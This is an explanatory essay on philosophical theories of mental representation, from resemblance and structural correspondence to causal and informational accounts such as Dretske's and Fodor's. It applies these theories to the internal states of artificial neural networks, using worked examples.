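# Can a neural network's internal states represent the environment without resembling it?

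## What the question means

A representation is a part of a system that stands for something else, often something outside the system. Words, photographs and road maps are familiar examples. Psychologists and neuroscientists also posit representations inside the head to explain how people and animals perform tasks. In an example adapted from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a pedestrian steps out of the way of an approaching taxi because a pattern of activity in the pedestrian's brain stands for the taxi and guides the legs. Researchers use the same terms to describe the activity inside artificial neural networks, the trained programs behind image recognition and chatbots.

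Philosophers call this aboutness intentionality, and they disagree over where it comes from. Some hold that a state is about a thing because it resembles that thing. Others hold that it is about the thing because the thing causes it, or because the state reliably depends on the thing in some way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* gives the example of a thought about a sheep, which might be about the sheep because it looks like one or because it goes back to an encounter with one. A list of numbers inside a computer does not look like a sheep, but it may resemble sheep, fields or cities in a more abstract way, and much of the dispute about networks concerns that possibility.

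### Content, vehicles and error

The content of a representation is what it is about, or what must be true for it to be correct. The vehicle is the physical or computational state that carries the content. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, gives the example of someone planning dinner who thinks that each person needs 150 grams of pasta. The content is that each person needs 150 grams, and the vehicle is whatever state of the cook's brain carries it. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) uses the neutral term "internal state" because it is often useful to talk about vehicles before deciding whether they carry any content. The term covers both a pattern in a brain scan and the activity of units in an artificial network.

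When a visitor presses a doorbell, a circuit closes, the bell rings, and someone in the kitchen hears it. The sound is the vehicle, and its content is roughly that someone is at the door. The sound is causally connected to the visitor but does not resemble them. The philosopher Fred Dretske used the doorbell to explain what it means for a signal to carry information. According to Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, a signal carries the information that a condition holds if the condition's probability is 1 given the signal and what the receiver already knows, but less than 1 given that knowledge alone. The sound carries the information that the bell is ringing. If the bell rings only when someone presses the button, the sound also carries the information that someone pressed it. Baker and colleagues do not require certainty. They count a state as carrying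 information about a condition if the two are statistically dependent and the dependence is not spurious.

Information in Dretske's sense cannot be false. The blog post *Hearing eardrums, a problem for informational semantics?* quotes a case from his 1981 book in which a doorbell's wires short-circuit, so that it sometimes rings when nobody is outside. The sound still carries the information that the bell is ringing, but it no longer carries any about the button. The listener gets less information than before, but no false information. Yet a person who gets up to answer the door has made a mistake, and most people would call the ring a false alarm, because its content was that someone was at the door and nobody was.

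A state misrepresents when its content does not fit the world on that occasion. A theory of content has to allow for misrepresentation because it explains a good deal. As Shea points out, getting the time wrong by fifteen minutes explains why a traveller reached the platform nearly fifteen minutes after the train left. Measuring information does not capture such errors. Baker and colleagues describe a person wearing prism glasses that flip the incoming image, who reaches to the left for an object on the right. The wearer's visual states depend on the scene as reliably as those of someone without the glasses, so they carry the same amount of information, but only the wearer gets the object's location wrong.

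With a city map, the layout matters more than the chain of causes. The printed marks are the vehicles, and they represent the streets, bridges and squares. A walker can use the map to get from the station to the museum because the marks for both are arranged correctly relative to the marks for the streets between them. If the mapmaker draws a bridge too far upstream, the map misrepresents the city, and a walker who follows it reaches the river where there is no bridge.

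People gave the doorbell and the map their meaning. Householders treat the ring as a sign of visitors, and mapmakers and readers share conventions about symbols and labels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the percent sign and the red octagon at a road junction as further examples of such derived meaning. Thoughts seem to be different, since a person can think about percentages without any agreement about what the thought means. If all content came from interpretation, each interpretation would need another to give it content, and so on without end. So some states must have underived content, which doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation or agreement.

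The distinction between original and derived content matters for neural networks because engineers label parts of them. If an engineer calls part of a network the "dog unit", the label gives that unit at most derived content, which depends on how people interpret it. The philosophical question is whether the network's state would be about dogs if nobody had labelled it.

Having content is a weaker property than understanding or being conscious. Someone walking down a busy street tracks the path and other people's movements while attending to something else, and Shea treats that tracking as processing representations, whether or not any of it is conscious. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, separates what a language model's internal states represent from whether the model understands language. Dretske made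 a similar distinction for simpler systems, denying that voltmeters believe anything although a voltmeter's pointer carries information about voltage. A network could have states that are about the weather without understanding a forecast or being conscious.

### Two kinds of resemblance

A portrait resembles its sitter by sharing properties such as shape and colour. This is first-order resemblance. Brain activity has little first-order resemblance to what it represents. For example, a pattern of firing that stands for a tomato is neither red nor round.

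Structural correspondence is more abstract. The vehicles need not share any properties with the things they represent, as long as the relations among the vehicles match relations among the things. In a musical score, a note printed higher on the staff stands for a sound of higher pitch. Height on the page and pitch are different properties, but they put the notes in the same order. A paper map has both structural correspondence and first-order resemblance because, as Shea notes, it uses spatial relations to represent spatial relations.

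In the hippocampus, a region of the rat's brain, neurons called place cells each fire when the rat is in a particular spot. The cells are not physically arranged the way the spots are, but cells for neighbouring spots tend to activate one another, so the strength of co-activation corresponds to nearness on the ground. Some brain areas do keep a spatial layout, such as the primary visual cortex, where the arrangement of neurons follows that of the retina. Neuroscientists debate whether later processing depends on this layout.

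The idea has an exact definition, which Shea states and Artiga (2026), in *Understanding Structural Representations*, repeats in slightly different notation. Take a set of vehicles with a relation R among them, and a set of things with a relation S among them. There is a structural correspondence between the two if there is a mapping f, which assigns one thing to each vehicle and leaves no thing out, such that for every pair of vehicles a and b:

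R(a, b) holds exactly when S(f(a), f(b)) holds.

Suppose a map of south Wales has three points on it, p, q and r, from left to right. Let f assign Swansea to p, Cardiff to q and Newport to r. Let R be "lies to the right of" and S be "lies to the east of". On the paper, q is to the right of p, and r is to the right of both. On the ground, Cardiff is east of Swansea, and Newport is east of both. Neither relation holds in any other case, so the condition is met for every pair. If f instead assigned Cardiff to p and Swansea to q, the condition would fail, because q would still be to the right of p but Swansea is not east of Cardiff.

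Whether a correspondence exists depends on the mapping. Place names on a printed map show which mapping the mapmaker intended, but brains and networks have no such labels. The choice of relations is also open. The left-to-right order of p, q and r matches the west-to-east order of three towns, and it matches the birth order of three sisters just as exactly. Shea shows that if any list of pairs counts as a relation, then for any two sets of the same size and any one-to-one mapping between them, every relation on the second set has a corresponding relation on the first. Few theorists therefore think that a correspondence alone can determine content. Most add that the system must exploit the correspondence, meaning that the system's success at some task depends on it.

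The definition is also stricter than real correspondences, which are partial and approximate. It lets two vehicles stand for the same thing (mathematicians call such a mapping a homomorphism, and reserve isomorphism for the one-to-one case), but it allows no exceptions. An underground map preserves the order of stations and the connections between lines but distorts the distances. In Shea's example, two points 6.5 centimetres apart on a map represent that Cardiff is 65 kilometres east of Swansea, and a printing error of half a millimetre would not mislead a driver. Shea therefore treats the exact definition as an idealisation, and asks how closely a correspondence held on the occasions when it helped the system succeed.

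### What the internal states of a network are

An artificial neural network is a calculation in many steps. Its basic elements are units, which form layers, and each unit takes a numerical value called its activation. To compute that value in a simple network, the program multiplies each number coming from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function:

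activation = g(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Here the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, b is the constant, and g is the fixed function. A common choice of g leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With inputs of 0.5 and 0.2, weights of 2 and −1, and a constant of zero, the activation is 0.8. If the weights are −2 and 1 instead, the sum is −0.8, so the activation is zero. Language models also combine numbers from different positions in a text, but each layer still produces lists of numbers.

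A network's activations change with every input, but its weights, which training sets, stay fixed while the network is in use. The weights usually start out random. The training program repeatedly feeds in an example, compares the output with the desired one, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. For an image classifier, the desired output may be the name of the object in the picture. For a language model, it is the next word, or piece of a word, in a passage someone wrote. The designers choose the examples and the measure of error, but they do not normally decide what a unit in the middle of the network should stand for, so they cannot learn what it represents from their own plans.

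The activations of a whole layer at one moment form an activation pattern. Williams describes the usual way of picturing this pattern, as a point in a space with one axis for each unit. If a layer has three units with activations 0.8, 0 and 0.3, its pattern is a point in three-dimensional space. Activation spaces in large models have thousands of dimensions because each layer has thousands of units, but one can still compute the distance between two points or check whether one point lies between two others. In language models, the points for "town" and "city" tend to lie close together, some way from those for "income" and "payment". Such relations can serve as R in the definition above. The distances are mathematical and don't depend on where the numbers are stored on a chip.

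### Four questions in one

If a network's states represent lemons, they do so without being yellow or sour. Networks that represent anything normally do so without first-order resemblance, meaning that their states don't share the properties of what they represent. The harder problem concerns structural correspondence, and it divides into four questions that need different kinds of evidence.

Some philosophers hold that resemblance, in the form of structural correspondence, is the only relation that can ground content. Williams contrasts this strong view with a weaker one, on which correspondence grounds some contents while other relations, such as correlation, ground others. Shea takes the weaker view. A doorbell can signal a visitor without resembling one, but its content derives from the people who installed it, so it does not show that underived content can exist without resemblance.

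One question is whether a causal link is enough for a state to represent something. On the crudest causal theory, a state represents whatever causes it. This makes error impossible, so more serious causal theories add conditions that allow for it. Someone could accept one of these theories and still think that networks are full of structural correspondences. Those correspondences would be interesting facts about the networks' engineering, but they would not help give the states their content.

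Whether trained networks mirror the world is an empirical question, and the answer may vary between networks or between layers of the same network. Even a clear positive result needs interpreting. Williams notes that a correspondence between a language model's states and the world could be a coincidence. The states could also correspond directly to patterns in text, which themselves correspond to the world, and those patterns could be what explains the model's behaviour.

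The remaining question is whether the network uses the mirroring. In Artiga's example, a traveller using a map of Europe to get from Paris to Berlin relies on the distances and connections between the dots, not merely on the fact that each dot stands for a city. A network might contain an equally good map and not use it. Baker and colleagues distinguish three things that researchers often conflate: a state may carry information, the information may be in a format that later processing could use, and later processing may actually use it. Shea suggests a rough test for correspondences, which is to ask how much greater accuracy would raise the system's chances of success and lower accuracy would reduce them. This is hard to test in an animal, but in an artificial network a researcher can change the activations directly and see what happens to the output.

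## Resemblance theories and the case against them, up to 1977

### Why likeness seemed to explain aboutness

One explanation of why a thought is about a horse rather than a sheep is that the thought somehow resembles a horse. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this idea to Plato, who held that all horses share a form, whatever they are made of, and that a person thinking about a horse has that form in mind. The idea also helps explain how people can reason about things that are not in front of them. A builder can count the windows of an unbuilt house by looking at the blueprint, and if a thought shares the form of a horse, a person can likewise learn about horses by examining the thought.

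Aristotle developed the idea into a theory of perception and thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Psychology* sets out three conditions for perceiving an object. The perceiver must have a capacity to receive the object's perceptible form, the object must act on that capacity and pass the form to it, and the capacity must come to share the form as a result. Tofu next to garlic takes on the garlic's smell without perceiving it, because tofu lacks this capacity. Aristotle explained thinking in the same way, writing that when someone thinks of a stone, only the stone's form is in the soul, not the stone itself.

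Scholars disagree about how literally to take this. On one reading, the eye of someone looking at a robin's egg becomes speckled, which would be first-order resemblance. On another, the eye and the egg share a form only in the way a blueprint and a house do. The encyclopedia favours the blueprint reading for thought. Anything that has the form of a house in the way bricks and mortar do can give shelter. Aristotle believed the mind has no bodily organ, so it cannot give shelter and cannot have the form in that way. The blueprint reading brings Aristotle close to structural correspondence. On any reading, the theory is also partly causal, because the object has to act on the perceiver.

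In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, Locke and Hume held that ideas are images of objects, which the senses impress on the mind. In section 8 of *A Treatise Concerning the Principles of Human Knowledge* (1710), George Berkeley rejects the suggestion that ideas are copies of things outside the mind, because "an idea can be like nothing but an idea". A colour can only be like another colour, and a shape like another shape. Berkeley then asks whether people can perceive the supposed originals. If they can, the originals are ideas, since he holds that people perceive nothing else. If they can't, a colour would have to be like something invisible, which he thinks makes no sense.

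The paper *Why Can An Idea Be Like Nothing But Another Idea?* interprets this passage as showing that, for Berkeley, ideas represent their objects by resembling them. Scholars call the quoted claim the likeness principle. Together, these two claims imply that ideas cannot represent anything outside minds. Bartha (2022), in *Resemblance, Representation and Scepticism*, finds that Berkeley also uses the principle in the *Notebooks* and in the first of the *Three Dialogues*.

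The argument is valid, so anyone who thinks that ideas can be about mind-independent objects has to reject one of its premises. One option is to deny that likeness requires shared properties, since structural correspondence is a kind of likeness that does not require them. But this reply assumes that things outside the mind stand in relations to one another, which Berkeley would not have granted because he held that size, shape, motion and number also exist only in the mind. The other option is to deny that representation requires resemblance.

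### Descartes on words, engravings and nerves

René Descartes had taken the second option more than seventy years before Berkeley, in his treatise on light and vision, the *Optics* (1637; English translation in *The Philosophical Writings of Descartes*). Aristotle's followers in the universities held that objects send images of themselves through the senses to the brain. Descartes objected that they could not explain how objects form these images or how the nerves carry them.

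Descartes also argued that the images were unnecessary, since words and other signs can make people think of things they do not resemble. Ortín Nadal (2024), in *Descartes on Natural Signs and the Case of Sensory Perception*, connects this remark with similar ones throughout Descartes's work. Engravings, which people do take to be likenesses, are an even better example, because a picture sometimes has to differ in shape from an object to represent it well. Ben-Yami (2023), in *The Development of Descartes' Idea of Representation by Correspondence*, quotes Descartes's observation that an engraver working in perspective often represents a circle better with an oval than with another circle, and a square better with a rhombus.

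Descartes knew that there is a picture at the back of the eye, and told readers they could see it in the eye of a dead animal. He accepted that the picture keeps some resemblance to the object as it passes into the brain, but denied that people see by means of this resemblance, because that would require another pair of eyes inside the brain to look at the picture. In his view, the movements that make up the picture act directly on the soul, and nature has arranged for each kind of movement to produce a particular sensation. For example, a blow to the eye makes a person see flashes in the dark, although the blow is nothing like light, and the same force could produce a sound at the ear or a pain elsewhere.

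The point about inner eyes is a strong objection to any theory on which a likeness matters only because someone notices it, but it doesn't affect a theory on which a system uses a correspondence without looking at it. Descartes himself had built a device that worked this way. Ben-Yami traces the idea of correspondence without resemblance to Descartes's early mathematics, including a compass with sliding rulers that he described in notes from 1619–1620. The rulers form a series of similar triangles, so their sides increase by a constant ratio. If the shortest side is 1 and the next is x, the following two are x² and x³. To solve the equation x³ = x + 2, the user opens the compass until the side of length x³ is 2 units longer than the side of length x, and then measures x, which is about 1.52. The lines represent numbers, which have no length, and the method works because adding lengths and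 taking their ratios matches adding and dividing numbers.

Descartes's comparison between brain movements and words is harder to interpret. Ortín Nadal argues that he meant it seriously and regarded brain states as natural signs, which nature has equipped the mind to interpret. Ben-Yami thinks that a similar passage about words in *The World*, an earlier work, makes only the point that a cause need not resemble its effect. Ortín Nadal agrees that Descartes's main problem was causal, namely how movements in the brain could produce sensations so unlike them. So although Descartes's answer has nature give brain movements their content, as speakers give words their meaning by convention, it does not explain how nature does this.

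### Peirce's icons, indices and symbols

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce developed a general classification of signs that separates likeness from causal connection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce's Theory of Signs* dates its first version to 1867. In Peirce's 1894 version, *What Is a Sign?*, an icon, or likeness, conveys an idea of a thing by imitating it, as an artist's sketch does. An index shows something about a thing because it is physically connected with it, as a weathercock is with the wind. A symbol is associated with its meaning by usage, as most words are.

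One sign can belong to more than one of these classes. A photograph resembles its subject, but Peirce pointed out that it does so because the way it was produced physically forced it to match the subject point by point. In that respect, he counted photographs as indices.

Peirce also argued that a pure likeness conveys no information. A drawing of a wheel does not show whether any such wheel exists. A map cannot show where a place is unless something connects the map to ground the reader knows, such as a marked locality, a scale and the points of the compass. The map of Brobdingnag, the land of giants in *Gulliver's Travels*, has coastlines like any other map but cannot direct anyone to a real place. An unlabelled map of the Arctic could show the position of a newly found island, because readers would recognise the outline of Iceland and know that nowhere else on Earth has such a coast. Peirce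 wrote that this knowledge makes the map an index as well as an icon.

In Peirce's account, likeness describes a thing and a physical connection picks it out. But it does not explain underived content, because it makes every sign depend on interpretation. In the encyclopedia's example, a molehill is a sign of moles only when someone understands it as one. In his early work, Peirce held that this understanding is itself a sign that needs further interpretation, so he accepted the endless series that underived content is meant to stop.

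### What Goodman's argument refutes

Another American philosopher, Nelson Goodman, made the best-known attack on resemblance theories in the opening pages of *Languages of Art* (1968). He argued against the view that a picture represents an object if and only if it resembles the object to an appreciable degree.

Goodman observed that resemblance is reflexive. An object resembles itself as much as anything could, but it rarely represents itself. Resemblance is also symmetric, so if a portrait resembles the Duke of Wellington, the Duke resembles the portrait just as much, but he does not represent it. Two things can also be very much alike without either representing the other. Cars from the same assembly line are not pictures of one another, and a man does not normally represent his twin brother. Goodman concluded that no degree of resemblance is enough for representation.

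The formula fails even if we apply it only to pictures. Goodman's example was Constable's painting of Marlborough Castle. The painting is flat canvas covered in paint, so it resembles any other painting more than it resembles the castle, yet it represents the castle.

These arguments also apply to structural correspondence. Any set of things corresponds to itself, because each member can map to itself. A one-to-one mapping from a map to a region can be reversed, so the region also corresponds to the map.

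The arguments refute the claim that resemblance is sufficient for representation. They leave open whether it is one ingredient among others, because a relation can lack symmetry even if part of it is symmetric. A tracing, for example, has the same outline as the original and was made by following the original's lines. Having the same outline is reflexive and symmetric, but the original is not a tracing of its copy, and no drawing is a tracing of itself. Collins (2009), in *The Nature and Implementation of Representation in Biological Systems*, develops a theory of mental representation with this structure. A state's causal history determines which thing it is about, and a correspondence between systems of relations determines what it represents that thing as being like. Causation runs in one direction and picks out particular things, while a correspondence, like a description, can fit many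 things at once.

Goodman went further and denied that resemblance is necessary, arguing that almost anything can stand for almost anything else. This is true of things people use as signs. A dinner guest describing a battle can use a pepper pot to stand for a ship. But the pepper pot's content is derived, like the doorbell's, so a defender of resemblance can accept everything Goodman wrote about pictures and still hold that brain states or network states need some structural correspondence.

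An older difficulty is that resemblance is ambiguous in a way that thought is not. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits William of Ockham, in the Middle Ages, with first raising it against the theory of shared forms. Ludwig Wittgenstein later gave the example of a picture of a man walking up a hill, which could equally show him sliding or walking backwards down it. A thought about Gandhi is not also about everyone who looks like him but, as Goodman noted, an image that resembles Gandhi also resembles all of those people.

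Dennis Stampe pointed out a related difficulty in a 1977 paper that helped start modern causal theories of content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on those theories explains it with a photograph of Judy, who has an identical twin, Trudy. The photograph resembles Trudy as much as it resembles Judy, so resemblance cannot be what makes it a photograph of Judy. A bad photograph of Judy might even look little like either twin. The photograph is of Judy because she played the right causal role in producing it.

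The example is good evidence that a causal link can single out one individual from among several that are alike, and that likeness cannot, but it doesn't support a full causal theory. The camera and the light also helped to produce the photograph, so "the right causal role" needs an explanation that excludes them. The photograph may also show that Judy was smiling, and the obvious explanation of how it does so is that the marks on the paper are arranged like the features of her face.

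### Newman's objection to pure structure

Some theorists would reply that the mistake is to compare individual things, such as a picture and a face, when the resemblance that matters is between whole systems of relations. Structuralism of this kind was influential early in the twentieth century. Sprevak and Fallon, in *Intro to the Symposium*, describe recent work by Mazviita Chirimuuta connecting current ideas about structural representation with structuralist movements of that period in mathematics, physics and philosophy. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell argued that people can infer the structure of the physical world from the relations among their own perceptions, but cannot know the intrinsic nature of the things in it.

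The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928 that if we know only that some relation gives the world a certain structure, we know almost nothing about the world beyond facts about how many things it contains. This is because any collection with enough things in it has a relation with that structure.

Shea's point about lists of pairs, applied to a small network, shows why. Suppose one unit has an activation of 0.9 in pattern a, 0.5 in pattern b and 0.1 in pattern c. The relation "has a higher activation than" then holds between a and b, a and c, and b and c. If the cities Lima, Oslo and Cairo are assigned to a, b and c in that order, an exact correspondence requires only defining a relation that holds between Lima and Oslo, Lima and Cairo, and Oslo and Cairo, and in no other case. The relation needs no geographical meaning. A suitable relation can be defined for each of the six ways to assign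 the cities to the patterns. The correspondence therefore gives no reason to say that pattern a represents Lima rather than Oslo.

The obvious remedy is to allow only relations that exist independently of the list. If the relation among the cities has to be "is north of", only one of the six assignments works, the one that pairs a with Oslo, b with Cairo and c with Lima. The correspondence is then a substantive fact, and it is very unlikely to occur by chance when there are more items. Ten items have more than 3.6 million possible assignments, only one of which matches a given strict ordering.

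But this does not settle which relation is the right one. If the relation is "is west of", the only assignment that works is Lima for a, Oslo for b and Cairo for c. Both relations are ordinary, and pattern a goes with a different city in each case. Collins calls this the non-uniqueness problem and considers it the usual reason theories based on resemblance or isomorphism fail, as the problem of error is for causal theories.

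Newman was writing about knowledge of the physical world rather than mental content, but Russell's response bears on both. Russell conceded the point in a letter to Newman, saying he had never really meant that people know only structure. He had always assumed that perceptions and physical events are connected in space and time. Such a connection would help determine which things the structure belongs to, and structure alone cannot supply it.

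### Similar states for similar things

Psychologists treated structural correspondence as a testable hypothesis about the mind. In *Second-Order Isomorphism of Internal Representations* (1970), Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman argued that researchers should look for a structural correspondence, which they called a second-order isomorphism, instead of a likeness between an object and the internal state that represents it. The state that represents a square need not be square, but it should be functionally closer to the state for a rectangle than to the state for a green flash or the taste of a persimmon.

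To test the idea, they asked people to judge how similar 15 US states are in shape. Participants ranked the 105 possible pairs from most to least similar, once from memory, given only the states' names, and once using drawings of the outlines. The two sets of judgments were very similar. Even when people had seen only the names, their judgments reflected identifiable features of the outlines, such as whether a state's borders were straight or irregular.

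A printed name such as "Oregon" does not resemble Oregon's shape, so the participants must have relied on memory. Their memories preserved the similarities among the shapes well enough to give nearly the same ranking as the drawings did. This is good but indirect evidence for a second-order isomorphism. Shepard and Chipman inferred the relations among internal states from the participants' judgments, without recording brain activity, and many different physical arrangements could have produced the same rankings.

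The proposal partly answers Newman, because it restricts the relation among the internal states to one that affects what people do, in this case how they rank the pairs. A later paper, *Second order isomorphism*, goes further. It traces difficulties in the usual interpretation to the assumption that representations are static, and proposes giving the internal states and their relations an active role, so that collections of them can carry out tasks involving analogy.

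But it is hard to distinguish things that are nearly alike by similarity, as with the twins. Colorado and Wyoming are both almost perfect rectangles, so Colorado is about as similar to Oregon, Florida or any other state as Wyoming is. If the internal states for the two were swapped, the pattern of similarities would hardly change. Yet someone who remembers the shape of Colorado is remembering Colorado rather than Wyoming, and the pattern of similarities does not explain why.

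## Causal and informational theories, from 1977

According to a causal theory, a memory can be of Colorado rather than Wyoming because it came from encounters with maps of Colorado, just as Stampe's photograph is of Judy because it came from her. A state could likewise be about dogs because dogs cause it, whether or not it resembles them.

Any brain state has many causes. *How Neurons Mean* (Eliasmith, 2000) gives the example of someone who sees a dog. The dog causes the person's "dog" state, but so do the photons that hit the retina, and so do the dog's ancestors. A causal theory has to identify which of these causes determine the state's content. It can't pick them out as the causes the state is about, because that would assume what the theory is supposed to explain.

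### Natural signs and normal conditions

Smoke means fire, and twelve rings in a tree stump mean that the tree was twelve years old when it died. These meanings don't depend on anyone's agreement. There are as many rings as years, but a causal theorist would say the rings show the tree's age because each year's growth produced one.

According to Ryder's *Problems of representation II* (2009), Paul Grice noted in 1957 that "means" has a special sense when people apply it to natural signs like these. This kind of meaning, like the information in a doorbell's ring, cannot be false. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Colleen has spots that look like measles. If something else caused them, they never meant measles, even if her doctor thought they did. The sentence "Colleen has measles" can be false, because it means the same thing even when she is well. Thoughts can also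 be false, so a causal theory has to explain how they acquire a kind of meaning that spots and smoke lack.

Stampe explained misrepresentation by appealing to normal conditions. In a very bad season a tree may not grow a ring, so a twelve-year-old tree may have only eleven. On his proposal, the rings still represent an age of eleven years, because a tree with eleven rings is eleven years old when conditions are normal. Similarly, a brain state could mean "dog" because only dogs cause it at close range and in good light. If a fox causes it on a dark night, the state misrepresents the fox as a dog.

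Jerry Fodor raised two objections to this approach in a 1984 paper, which the Stanford entry summarises. If only dogs cause the state in good light, it could just as well mean "dog in good light" as "dog". And even if it means "dog" in good light, a theorist has to explain why it doesn't mean "dog or fox" in the dark, when foxes cause it too. Ryder adds that the right conditions seem to depend on the content. People need good light to recognise a tuba but darkness to recognise a star. So a theorist must know what a state is about before listing its normal conditions.

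### Dretske's definition and the disjunction problem

Fred Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) bases content on the kind of information the doorbell illustrated, where a signal must make certain something that was uncertain before. This requirement is very strict. In Ryder's example, the alcohol in a thermometer normally stands at 3.5 centimetres when the air is at 10°C. But if alcohol leaked through a small hole in the glass, the column could stand at the same height in warmer air. So the height makes only a long disjunction certain: either the glass is intact and the air is at 10°C, or the glass has a hole of a certain size and the air is at 10.5°C, and so on.

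The same thing happens with a unit that responds to dogs. Suppose that 20% of the scenes it receives contain a dog, 5% contain a fox, and 75% contain neither. The unit fires at 90% of the dogs, 40% of the foxes and nothing else. In 1,000 scenes it fires at 180 of the 200 dogs and 20 of the 50 foxes, which makes 200 firings in all. Writing P(A | B) for the probability of A given B, we get:

P(dog | fires) = 180/200 = 0.9

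P(dog or fox | fires) = 200/200 = 1

Before the unit fires, the probability of a dog or fox is only 0.25. By Dretske's definition, the firing carries the information that there is a dog or a fox, but not that there is a dog. If that information is the unit's content, the unit means "dog or fox" and makes no mistake about the 20 foxes. Fodor gave this difficulty its best-known name, the disjunction problem, in a 1984 paper. It affects any simple causal theory, because each new cause of a state can be added to the disjunction, and then the state never misrepresents anything.

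The firing also makes it certain that the scene contains a mammal. Dretske excluded such general contents by requiring the content to be the most specific information that a state carries. This requirement helps explain how someone can recognise a tuba without having heard of brass instruments, although every tuba is one. It doesn't exclude "dog or fox", because that is already the most specific candidate that the firing makes certain.

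The disjunction problem also arises when no one has made an error. In an example discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content*, someone hears the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" and thinks of a dog. The question caused the thought, but the listener hasn't mistaken anything for a dog. A causal theory still has to explain why the thought means "dog" rather than "dog or question about Fido".

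Dretske tried to solve the problem by arguing that a state acquires its content during a learning period, when a teacher makes sure that the learner responds to real dogs in good conditions. If anything else causes the state later, the state misrepresents it. For example, if the teacher never shows a fox, the unit fires only at dogs during training. P(dog | fires) is then 1, so the unit comes to mean "dog". When it fires at a fox after training, it misrepresents the fox.

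Fodor replied that learning has no clear end, since children use a word both rightly and wrongly for a long time before settling on one use. This objection has less force against artificial networks, whose weights stay fixed after training. But Fodor also pointed out that a fox would have set off the state if one had appeared just before training ended. Training therefore produced a state that responds to both dogs and foxes, even though the learner hadn't yet met a fox. Appealing to the teacher's intention that the state be about dogs would make the state's content derived, because that intention is itself a state with content.

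### Giving up certainty

Later theorists dropped the requirement of certainty and compared the different things a state might represent. In *A statistical referential theory of content* (2001), Marius Usher proposed that a concept represents the class of objects most likely to have caused it, as measured by mutual information, rather than whatever caused it on a particular occasion. Eliasmith had developed a similar theory based on statistical dependence, as part of an account of how neurons represent.

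The relevant measure is pointwise mutual information. It takes the probability of a condition given the state, divides it by the probability of the condition beforehand, and expresses the result as a logarithm. For the unit above:

dog: log₂(0.9 / 0.2) = log₂ 4.5 ≈ 2.17 bits

dog or fox: log₂(1 / 0.25) = log₂ 4 = 2 bits

fox: log₂(0.1 / 0.05) = log₂ 2 = 1 bit

When the unit fires, "a dog is present" is less probable than "a dog or a fox is present", but the firing increases the probability of the first by a larger factor. On this measure, the unit means "dog", and its responses to foxes are errors.

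The result doesn't depend on how common dogs and foxes are. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, use Bayes's theorem to show why. For any candidate c:

P(c | fires) / P(c) = P(fires | c) / P(fires)

P(fires) is the same for every candidate, so the ranking depends only on how often the unit fires when the candidate is present, which is 0.9 for dogs and 0.4 for foxes. For "dog or fox" it is a weighted average of the two, so it is lower than 0.9 as long as there are some foxes. Suppose dogs appear in 1% of scenes and foxes in 24%. About 91% of the firings are then responses to foxes, but "dog" still scores highest, with 3.10 bits against 2 bits for "dog or fox" and 1.93 bits for "fox", so the theory allows a state to be wrong most of the time.

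The result does depend on how reliably each animal sets off the unit. If the unit fired at 95% of foxes, it would mean "fox", however rare foxes were. The result also depends on which candidate meanings the theorist considers. Suppose half of the dogs in the original scenes are in good light and half in poor light, and the unit fires at all of the dogs in good light and 80% of those in poor light. It still fires at 90% of dogs overall, but "dog in good light" scores log₂(1 / 0.2), or 2.32 bits, which is more than "dog". Ryder regards this as a major problem for probabilistic theories. The conditions that correlate best with a state tend to include ideal circumstances for recognising something, and those circumstances are not part of what people think when they recognise it.

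Information theorists usually use "mutual information" for an average over all the possible outcomes, including those in which the unit stays silent. Ranking contents by this average can favour the disjunction "dog or fox" over "dog". In the original scenes, the unit carries an average of 0.49 bits about whether a scene contains a dog, and 0.54 bits about whether it contains a dog or fox. A three-way division into dogs, foxes and neither scores higher still, at 0.58 bits. Roche and Sober consider a two-step rule that first finds the division with the highest average and then the member of it with the highest pointwise score. With these three divisions, that rule gives "dog" again, but only because the theorist included the three-way division.

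Robert Rupert's best test theory (1999) limits the candidates for what a mental term refers to to natural kinds, such as biological species and chemical substances. This excludes "dog or fox" and "dog in good light". The term then refers to the kind whose members cause it most efficiently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a record of one individual's encounters with three kinds. The term occurs in four out of six encounters with the first kind, all three encounters with the second, and one out of four with the third. It refers to the second kind, which causes it every time, even though the first causes it more often in total.

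Only actual encounters count on this theory, so it doesn't matter that a surgeon's electrode could have produced the same state. But the encyclopedia describes a child who hears "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?" more often than they meet pigs, and who doesn't always recognise a pig as one. The question may then cause the child's "pig" state more reliably than pigs do. Since questions may count as a kind of linguistic item, the theory could imply that the child's term refers to the question. The theory is also restricted to natural kinds, so it doesn't explain how states represent chairs, danger or Tuesdays.

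### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own theory, which he published in 1987 and refined in 1990, compares causal links instead of probabilities. Foxes cause the "dog" state only because people mistake them for dogs, so this link depends on the one between dogs and the state. The reverse isn't true, because dogs would go on causing the state even if everyone learned to recognise foxes. According to Fodor, a state S means "dog" if it meets three conditions:

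1. It is a law that dogs cause S.
2. If anything other than dogs causes S, that link depends on the link between dogs and S, and the link between dogs and S doesn't depend on it.
3. The dependence holds at a single time, so that breaking the link between dogs and S would break the others at once.

The last condition is meant to exclude cases in which one link merely came before another. In Pavlov's experiments, a bell made dogs salivate only because food had done so earlier. But salivation doesn't mean food, so the history of a link is not enough to give a state content.

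The theory gives the right result for foxes and for questions about Fido. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa objected in 1994 that it fails for electrodes. A well-placed electrode could cause a pattern of neural activity whether or not dogs cause it, so the electrode's link to the pattern doesn't depend on the link between dogs and the pattern. Since this is probably true of almost any brain state, hardly any state would satisfy the second condition. The same applies to artificial networks, where a researcher can set a unit's activation directly.

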